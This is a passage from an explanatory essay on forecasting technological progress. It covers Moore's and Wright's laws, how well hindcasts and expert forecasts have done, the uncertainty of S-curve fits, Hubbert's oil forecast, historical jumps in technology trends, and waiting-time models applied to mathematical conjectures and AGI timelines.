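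The cost of sequencing a genome fell far below its earlier trend around 2008, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. In a random walk model, this drop is a very large shock. It makes later forecasts much less certain, but nothing in the earlier prices indicated that it was coming.

### Does it help to know future production?

Wright's law requires a figure for future production, which forecasters don't have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* tests the law using the production that actually followed. The tests cover 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, again with forecasts based on six years of data. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually had a similar error in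 the same direction.

The extra information helped so little because a forecaster can measure the effect of production on cost precisely only if the growth of cumulative production has varied a lot. It rarely has, because adding up many years of output smooths out the good and bad ones. In the data for beer, the growth rate of annual production typically varied by about nine percentage points, and that of cumulative production by less than two.

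Alberth (2008) found that experience curves were far better than a time trend, but used a different method, measuring how far ahead it forecast in doublings of production rather than years. The newer study covers more technologies, but neither tests how accurate the curves are when the forecaster must also predict production.

Extrapolating growth in production can go badly wrong. As a rough illustration, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is a minority of all the energy people use. They had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. Solar costs fell faster than their past trend over the same years, so the cost forecast was too high.

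### Experts and official projections

Many governments and companies ask experts instead of extending a curve. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches on six energy technologies. The researchers took experts' past estimates of future costs, generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for various starting years, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it overall.

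Nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress. The study attributes this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, social forces and markets. For example, Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, estimates that onshore wind's learning rate averaged 35% to 46% over about five years in the late 2010s, two to four times its long-term rate. The comparison is good evidence that curves did better than experts in energy, but it covers only six technologies from that sector and a single final year, so it provides little evidence about other fields.

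The experts' overconfidence is better established. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual results fall outside experts' stated ranges too often. Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Official projections of solar costs were even less accurate than a simple trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years, and none projected as much as 6% a year, or 46%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or 80%. Extending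 the long-term fall in module prices of about 10% a year would have given 65%, which is still too small but much closer.

The teams called these figures projections rather than forecasts because each described a scenario built on assumptions about policy and investment. Errors in them still matter, because the costs affect which energy sources a model selects. Way and colleagues blame much of the error on limits that modellers imposed by hand, such as a maximum speed of construction or a minimum price for solar power. Actual prices repeatedly fell below these minimums. They note that a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than any these models produced. The models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

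Way and colleagues also ran their own hindcasts on four technologies, using the production that actually followed. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The record for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, was short and volatile, so those forecasts were less accurate and their ranges were wide.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for forecasting technologies with short records. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs to be adapted for customers, and the forecaster uses the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Experts can judge these traits, but three technologies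 are a small test.

Even a correct learning rate may not produce an accurate forecast. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers differ considerably at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs elsewhere. Using a single worldwide experience curve means assuming that a factory in China makes a different kind of electrolyser cheaper in Germany, which may not be true.

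### How Moore's law fared

Moore's law has one of the longest records of any technological forecast. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years for 50 years gives 77 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip released in 2021, had 57 billion, or one doubling every 2.04 years. Very few 50-year forecasts come this close, although part of the increase came from making the chip much larger, and comparing two well-known chips is not a systematic test.

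Moore's revised forecast of 1975, that the number of components on a chip would double every two years, was the accurate one. His original forecast of annual doubling would have multiplied the number by about 1,000 over the next ten years, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

For decades, smaller transistors allowed processors to run at higher clock speeds. In the mid-2000s, those speeds stalled at a few gigahertz because the chips were getting too hot, but transistor counts kept rising. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. Someone who had correctly forecast the number of transistors on a chip in 2020 could still have been badly wrong about how fast an ordinary program would run.

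The industry also worked to make the forecast come true. In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, began organising a shared roadmap. It set out years in advance how small the features on chips should become and what equipment and materials this would require. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade, and the last edition in that series was for 2015.

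A new generation of chips requires lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies, and each risks wasting its investment if the others are late. A common schedule reduced that risk, and chipmakers that fell behind it could expect to lose customers to those that kept up. Companies met the schedule by steadily increasing their research effort. Moore's law was therefore accurate partly because the industry kept to a plan, and forecasters can't expect the same accuracy for a technology without such coordination.

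Coordination doesn't explain exponential progress in general, though. Nagy and colleagues found that beer and offshore gas pipelines also improved roughly exponentially, but much more slowly. Over periods longer than about 50 years, even computing doesn't follow a single exponential. Studies cited by Farmer and Lafond indicate that its rate of improvement has increased.

### Which technologies get into the databases

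The main objection to all these hindcasts is how their technologies were chosen. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data for a product that stayed comparable throughout. This excluded products that failed early or changed too much to measure. Many of the records came from earlier papers on experience curves, and the researchers who wrote them had reason to choose products whose costs followed such a curve. A large share of the chemical data came from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which promoted experience curves to its clients.

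Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, corn and refined sugar. They judged this from each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their test therefore leaves out the errors a forecaster would have made by extending the early price record of a product that later stopped improving.

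They reply that their subject is technologies that improve, and that removing a random half of the 53 barely changed how the errors grew. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual products, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a random half of a biased sample has the same bias. They also argue that better data would make the forecasts more accurate, since many of their records contain measurement errors and ignore changes in quality. That is plausible, but correcting those records wouldn't add the ones that are missing.

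*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* acknowledges that the data probably have "a strong sample bias", which limits how far the results apply elsewhere, and that no representative database exists. It also says the 20% learning rate reported in early studies is almost certainly a product of such bias.

There are probably many missing cases. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have stayed at roughly the same cost after inflation. Carbon capture, for example, has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper. The measured error ranges are therefore most trustworthy for a product that already has a long record of falling costs. When a new product has only three or four years of price data, a forecaster often can't tell whether it belongs to the minority that improves, but the error formula assumes that it does.

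## Why do a few data points fit several curves equally well?

The error formula for a random walk (with terms τ and τ²/m) applies only if the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. When the record is short, that choice is a large source of error, because the same data can fit both an exponential, which keeps rising, and an S-curve, which may flatten within a few years.

### How far apart are the two curves?

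At first, the logistic curve y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) closely follows the exponential E = K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by e^(r(t − t₀)) gives

y = E/(1 + E/K),

and rearranging this gives

(E − y)/E = y/K.

The left side is the proportion by which the S-curve lies below its early exponential. The right side is the share of the ceiling already reached. The two are equal at every date, so the S-curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point. If the ceiling is infinite, the gap disappears. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) therefore treats the exponential as a special case of the logistic.

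A logistic curve with ceiling K starts out close to an exponential curve, E. When the logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, E is one-ninth of K, and at the inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, E equals K. Growing ninefold takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doubling times. If E doubles every year, a technology at 10% of its ceiling will therefore reach its peak absolute growth in a little over three years, and the only sign of this so far is that it is 10% below E.

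Many measurements are too rough to reveal a gap of that size. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) uses an error of 10% per data point as its example. When Modis updated his figures on American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the old values had changed by up to 80%. The gap is also harder to see in practice because nobody observes E. A forecaster fits an exponential to the same points, and a slightly lower growth rate removes part of the gap.

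### Nine points and three forecasts

The table compares three curves fitted to invented measurements of 1.0, 1.9, 4.2, 7.6, 17, 31, 66, 125 and 235 in years 0 to 8. One is an exponential and the other two are logistic curves with ceilings fixed in advance at 1,000 and 10,000, so each curve has two free parameters. Each is a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the measurements, and the typical miss is the square root of the average squared residual.

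| Curve | Typical miss, years 0 to 8 | Year 8 (measured: 235) | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6% | 248 | 980 | 3,900 | 61,000 |
| S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | 4.3% | 246 | 910 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | 4.3% | 226 | 550 | 840 | 990 |

The curves fit the measurements almost equally well, but by year 16 the highest forecast is about 60 times the lowest. The curve with the lower ceiling reaches its inflection point before year 10, even though the measurements up to year 8 look like steady annual doubling.

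A measurement in year 9 would probably show whether the lower ceiling is right, since that curve gives 373 and the other two give 480 and 495. Telling the other two apart would take about three more years, because the quantity must grow another tenfold before the higher ceiling produces the same shortfall.

The forecaster could also let the software choose the ceiling. The best fit has a ceiling of about 1,800 and a typical miss of 3.8%. However, the 95% interval for the ceiling starts at roughly 700 and has no upper limit, because even an infinite ceiling fits the data well enough to be included.

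### How much of the curve does a forecaster need to see?

Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, simulated data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and tried to recover the curve from the data. He drew 16 points from the part of the curve below about 12% of the ceiling and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. His software could not find a best fit for these points, or for points that ran up to the inflection point. When the points reached 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95% they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Adding more points narrowed these ranges but didn't help the fits that had failed. His errors were the same size along the whole curve, and larger than the curve's values at the start, so this is a harder test than one with errors of a few percent.

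*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data, with tables that give the uncertainty of each parameter according to the error in the points and the share of the curve they cover. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.) In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), Modis applied the tables to three energy series.

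| Share of the curve covered | Data | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | US shale oil | ±30% | 95% |
| 50% | Rule of thumb, errors up to 10% per point | ±20% | 90% |
| 70% | World energy consumption | ±14% | 90% |
| 85% | US oil from traditional methods | ±2.8% | 95% |

These figures are useful only if the quantity follows a logistic curve, as the simulated data did by design. A forecaster also has to know how much of the curve the data cover, which depends on the ceiling the forecaster is trying to estimate. In the invented example, the nine points cover 24% of the curve if the ceiling is 1,000 and 2% if it is 10,000.

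*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data points reveal little about an S-curve's ceiling because early growth depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The ceiling matters only once growth slows. The paper describes a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow down. Below that level, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. A logistic curve slows slightly from the beginning, so in principle three perfect measurements determine it. But a forecaster who merely assumes that the curve is logistic gets what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

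Two simulated epidemics show how a few data points can fit several curves. Each population is split into a group of 10% and a group of 90%, which differ in immunity and incubation period. The two epidemics have the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases contain almost no information about the larger group. Something similar can happen when a product's first buyers are enthusiasts and most other people are not.

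Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that when the data end before the true inflection point, the fitted ceiling tends to be about twice the current level and the fitted inflection point close to the present. Modis noticed the same bias and compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, although he points out that this was within the expected error.

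*A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) notes that choosing a logistic curve already implies an upper limit, and mentions forecasts of the US population as an example. The best known is by Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, who fitted a logistic curve in 1920, when the country had about 106 million people, and got a ceiling of 197 million. The population passed that ceiling in the 1960s and now exceeds 330 million.

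### Choices that change the answer

The simplest fitting methods treat each point as independent evidence, but in technology records good and bad years tend to come in runs. If half of each year's deviation from the trend carries over into the next year, nine points contain about as much information about an average as three or four independent ones. A few slow years in a row may look like the top of an S-curve. *Determinism, Noise, and Spurious Estimations in a Generalised Model of Population Growth* shows that random fluctuations in a growth rate can produce series resembling exponential or logistic growth, however the population would have behaved without them, and that fits of those curves to the series are highly statistically significant. Using cumulative totals makes the problem worse because they are so smooth.

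The starting year of the data also affects the fitted curve. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) examined when internet audio matched the performance of compact discs. In the measurements, the crossover came in 1998. An exponential fitted to all the data gives 1996, and one fitted only to data from 1995 onwards gives 2001. There may be a good reason to start later, such as a change in technology. But a forecaster who tries several starting years and reports the one with the clearest acceleration or slowdown has in effect added a free parameter that the usual confidence interval doesn't account for.

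The fit also depends on whether errors are measured in raw units or in logarithms. In the invented example, a 10% error is 0.1 in year 0 and 23.5 in year 8, and the square of the later error is about 55,000 times as large. If every point missed by the same percentage, the last point would contribute 72% of the sum of squares and the last two 93%, so a raw fit depends almost entirely on those two. In logarithms, all nine points would count equally. Fitting the exponential in raw units instead of logarithms changes its doubling time from 1.01 years to 1.07 and lowers the forecast for year 16 from 61,000 to 42,000.

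Logarithms are appropriate when errors are roughly a constant percentage, as they often are for prices. Raw units are appropriate when errors have a constant size, as with an instrument that is always accurate to within half a degree. A forecaster should choose between them based on how the measurements were made, before looking at what each method predicts.

Adding parameters can make a curve more realistic but its forecasts worse. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) tests this on simulated satellite measurements of plants turning green in spring. A fourth parameter let the curve rise and level off at different speeds. When the true curve was an ordinary logistic, estimating the extra parameter raised the typical error in the date of 10% greenness from 3.1 days to 6.4, but barely changed the error at the midpoint. When the true curve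 was asymmetric, the extra parameter cut the average bias in the 10% date from 15 days to 5, but the typical error still rose from 16 days to 22 because the estimates varied much more.

### What tests of fit can settle

People often defend a trend by quoting its R², the share of the data's variation that the curve accounts for. All three curves have an R² of 0.999 when fitted to the logarithms of the invented data. The data rise more than 200-fold, so almost any curve that rises at about the right speed accounts for nearly all the variation. The differences that matter for the forecast are in the remaining 0.1%.

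A teaching exercise from SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College, includes a logistic fit with an R² of 0.998, but the 95% interval for its estimated ceiling of 799 runs from 280 to 1,318. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten functions to epidemics of sugarcane smut, a fungal disease, and all ten had a high R². Sandberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were not enough to reliably identify which curve had produced the data.

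A hindcast, also called a held-out test, is stricter. If the forecaster fits the curves only to years 0 to 6, the exponential comes out 12% too high in year 8 and the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 comes out 7% too low, which favours the S-curve. But if the year 8 measurement had been 250 instead of 235, about 6% higher, the exponential would have been 5% too high and the S-curve 12% too low. The test also covers only two years ahead, when the curves are still close together, so doing well on it is weak evidence that a curve will be accurate in year 16.

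A logistic curve with a free ceiling always fits at least as well as an exponential, since it can imitate one by making the ceiling enormous. Statisticians therefore subtract credit for extra parameters. The two common methods are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For least-squares fits they are

AIC = n·log(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n·log(S/n) + k·log n,

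where n is the number of points, S the sum of squared residuals and k the number of free parameters. The lower score is better.

On the nine invented points, the S-curve with the free ceiling beats the exponential by 1.3 on AIC and 1.1 on BIC, but statisticians usually treat differences below 2 as negligible. A version of AIC corrected for small samples, which they recommend for records this short, puts the exponential ahead by 3.9, so the ranking depends on the criterion. None of the three criteria separates the S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000, because those curves have the same number of free parameters and almost equal residuals.

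With many points, the penalties work well at rejecting needlessly complicated curves. But they compare only the curves the forecaster has supplied, and they reward accuracy over the range of existing data. If the cause of a future slowdown has not yet affected the measurements, no score calculated from them can account for it.

### Why processor speed stopped doubling

Processor clock speed is the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its Pentium 4 at 3,060 megahertz (3.06 gigahertz) in late 2002, an average of one doubling every 2.6 years. Extending that rate gives about 1,100 gigahertz in 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop processor that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

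Fitting an S-curve would not have helped predict the stall in clock speeds. Their growth had sped up in the years before it, with speeds doubling about every 1.7 years between the first Pentium in 1993 and the 2002 chip, so the data contained no slowdown from which a logistic fit could estimate a ceiling. The trend also ended within two or three years, much more abruptly than a symmetrical S-curve would level off after such a long rise. It looked more like the curves Sandberg and colleagues describe, which are exactly exponential until the limit takes effect.

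The warning was in a different data series, the power used per unit of chip area. A processor's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without producing much more heat per square centimetre. By about 2005 they could not lower it much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, had warned in 2001 that if trends continued, processors would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by about 2005. He based this on power and chip area, which anyone could measure at the time.

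### Hubbert and American oil

The geologist M. King Hubbert had an outside estimate of the ceiling. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he reasoned that if the total amount of recoverable oil is finite, cumulative production must level off and annual production must rise, peak and fall. According to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023), he predicted that annual oil production in the United States would follow a bell-shaped curve and peak between 1965 and 1970. Production peaked in 1970 and then declined.

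The range came from two estimates of the total. With 150 billion barrels, the predicted peak fell in about 1965, and with 200 billion, in about 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years because production was growing so fast. An error in the estimated total therefore changed the date fairly little, which helps explain why the forecast did well.

American production followed the bell curve closely until about 2008, nearly four decades after the peak. Companies then began extracting large amounts of oil from shale by hydraulic fracturing, which forces fluid into rock to crack it. Annual production passed the 1970 record in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts output in 2025 at a record 13.7 million barrels a day, about 40% above the 1970 level.

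AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that Hubbert's forecast depended on the technology, discovery rate and estimated total of the time. His ceiling was the oil people expected to recover with known methods, not all the oil underground, so a new method could raise it. The production record up to 2008 didn't indicate how much shale oil would become worth extracting. His forecast that world production would peak in about 2000 was less accurate. Science News' *The Oracle of Oil* reports that world production had exceeded that forecast by 2014, when it was over 30 billion barrels a year.

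Modis later fitted a separate S-curve to shale oil, using data up to April 2018, when he estimated that the curve was 30% complete. The fit was excellent, but together with the declining traditional wells, the curve gave a forecast of 2,900 million barrels for 2025. The EIA's figure comes to about 5,000 million, over 70% more. Giving the new technology its own curve did not avoid the problem of fitting a curve to early data.

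### What would narrow the range?

A physical limit helps most when it applies to the quantity being forecast. An ordinary silicon solar cell can convert at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27%. A forecast that raises efficiency by a fixed percentage each year would soon pass the limit. But the price of a panel also depends on factories, materials and wages, so the efficiency limit doesn't set a comparable floor on price.

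Knowing one of a curve's other parameters helps less in estimating its ceiling than it may seem. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew five noisy points from below the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate. They count this as an improvement, but they had assumed from the start that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so an estimate that ignored the data would have averaged exactly 1. Supplying the rate also slightly increased the spread between trials, from 0.14 to 0.19.

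Data on inputs can reveal a limit before output slows, as power density did for processors. If an industry has to keep doubling its research effort to maintain the same growth, a forecaster can ask how long it can continue to do so. This is still extrapolation, but limits on budgets, electricity supplies and the number of engineers are often easier to estimate than limits on performance.

Pooling data from many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did, shows roughly how often trends like this one have continued. If the collection includes trends that ended early, this is more useful than a slightly higher R² on a short series. But it still can't identify which curve a particular technology is following. With only the nine invented points, the forecast range for year 12 should include both 840 and 3,900. The same caution applies to the S-curves that analysts have fitted to AI data.

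## Can a model predict a breakthrough before it happens?

Extending a fitted curve can give a date for crossing a threshold, but not for a jump or a new invention, because neither shows up in the data until it has happened. A forecaster can still check how often such events occurred in the past and whether other measurements gave any warning of them.

### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans and chess programs. It expresses the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity was growing by two units a year and stood at 600 units when last measured. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95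 years:

size of jump = (gain since the last measurement / earlier yearly gain) − years elapsed.

The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and classed those of a hundred years or more as large. Many old records are sparse or erratic, and a point far from the trend may mean little, so they also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend.

The 38 trends studied included 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and clear departures from a trend. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the trends (32%) and came from ten events, since one invention can affect several trends.

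That share is probably much too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they collected about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered online requests for examples, and found others by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, identifies "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the 50.

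On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. Pooling all the years of all the records gives a lower rate, about 0.02% a year, partly because some records include thousands of years with poor data. With either rate, the safest forecast for a given trend over the next ten years is no large jump, which would nearly always be right but would miss every jump that did happen.

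Counting in years also makes large jumps almost impossible for fast-improving technologies. A quantity that grows by 1% a year needs to rise only 2.7-fold for a hundred-year jump, but one that doubles every year needs to rise a thousandfold for a ten-year jump. This may partly explain why AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in chess programs or telecommunications. It also found none in image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, although many researchers regard it as the start of modern AI.

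### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships for comparison. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of that trend.

But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the jump could hardly have been bigger in years, because the curve predicted ships of any size soon afterwards. About forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, so the curve that makes the jump look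 small would have greatly overestimated ship sizes over the next decade.

Changing the quantity can have as much effect as changing the curve.

| Event | Measure with a large jump | Size of jump | Measure with little or no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a 140-character message | About 2,100 years | Time to send a message of over 1,400 words, for which a ship was faster |
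| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 350 years | Aircraft speed records |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | Explosive power per dollar |

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Engineers can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. But its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The giant ship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

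AI Impacts found no jumps in measures that approximate a technology's overall value, but it had only three such measures, and the data for them were poor. A forecaster who expects a jump in some quantity should therefore check whether buyers care about that quantity. The same question applies to abrupt gains on AI benchmarks.

### Jumps that another trend could have revealed

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't fly far enough to affect the transatlantic record. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all those gains in speed. Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have treated the jump as the crossing of a threshold.

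Grace makes a similar argument about intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must be moving extremely fast when its engines stop. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in 1957, cut a weapon's travel time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that delivery speed would jump once rockets had enough range. She is writing with hindsight, and her argument explains why there had to be a jump better than it predicts when, since the date depends on how quickly range improves.

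Superconductors were harder to predict. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature had risen by an average of about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductors above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and in 1987 a related one worked above 90 kelvin, a gain that would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. Knowing the supposed limit would have made a forecast worse, because it would have justified an S-curve that leveled off near 30 kelvin, a third of the temperature reached in 1987.

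The record temperature then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before. Grace counts 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a forecaster should expect faster progress after a jump, not just move the old trend line up. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and the *Great Eastern* is a clear exception.

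### Long waits between improvements

A technology can also improve in steps while staying close to its long-term trend. In 2005 Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars, examined 14 technologies from four markets. They found long periods with no improvement followed by sudden large gains, rather than the single S-curve per technology that textbooks had taught managers to expect. For example, gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

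AI Impacts would not count every such step as a jump. If nothing happens for a hundred years and then a hundred years of expected progress arrives at once, its formula gives a jump of zero. Any record of the best product on sale will also be somewhat irregular, because it changes only when a company releases something better. But release dates can hardly explain a wait of two decades.

When progress comes in steps, forecasts are uncertain even if the average rate of progress never changes. If each step doubles a product's performance and each year has a 20% chance of bringing one, ten years will bring two steps on average, enough for a fourfold gain. But there is an 11% chance of no improvement at all and a 12% chance of at least a 16-fold gain. A forecaster who fits a smooth curve to ten years without a step would conclude that the technology had reached its limit.

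### How long do people wait for a discovery?

For a new invention there is no series to fit, but there may be a record of how long people waited for similar things. The simplest model of such waits gives the event the same chance of happening every year, called the hazard rate. If this rate is h, the chance that people are still waiting after t years is about

e^(−ht),

and the average wait is 1/h. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, half of all waits end within 69 years, and the average is 100. Under this model, past waiting makes no difference. A problem that has been open for 300 years is exactly as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday.

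Mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but haven't proved, suit this model because their dates are usually known. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them. A constant rate of 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well, but three models in which the rate changes as a conjecture gets older fitted about equally well. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, also used a Wikipedia list and got a half-life of 117 years, or about 0.6% a year. These rates imply average waits of 100 and about 170 years, respectively.

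The time it takes to prove a conjecture varies widely. A table in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists eight years for the Adams conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture.

Hisano and Sornette began their study because of a forecast in *New Scientist* about the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The forecast used the waiting times of 18 solved problems and gave about a 50% chance of an answer by 2024. Leaving out unsolved problems makes waits look too short, because the hardest problems are the ones still open. Hisano and Sornette revised the figure to 41%.

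Their revised figure still looks too high. A constant rate of 1% a year gives a 41% chance of solving a problem within 53 years, the time from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed P versus NP, to 2024. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, so at the same rate the chance of one in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%. Hisano and Sornette also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but reaching 41% in 12 years would take a rate of over 4% a year.

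Their main reason for doubting any constant rate is that the mathematics profession kept growing over the period the data cover. The number of conjectures posed has grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. The list is also incomplete. Conjectures proved within a few years rarely become famous enough to appear on it, so the waits for a proof look longer than they really are.

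AI may now be changing the rate as well. Scientific American describes at least two cases in which a language model, with little human input, found a valid proof for an unsolved problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the models' help on the Erdős problems had been closer to searching the literature. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, working with varying degrees of autonomy, solved more than half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems. A waiting-time model based on centuries of human work could not have predicted this change, and its forecasts may now be too pessimistic.

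### What a record of failure implies

Often nobody knows the hazard rate, and the only evidence is that the event hasn't happened yet. Years of failure then do matter, because they suggest that the rate is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out a rule for such cases by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every possible daily chance between 0 and 100% was equally likely at the start. The answer is then

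(N + 1)/(N + 2).

By the same reasoning, an invention that has not appeared in n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of appearing in the next year.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the next 16 years.

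Davidson considers this far too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Under the rule, researchers in 1956 would have had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each month counts as an attempt, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, p. The yearly chance after n failed years is then

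1/(n + 1/p).

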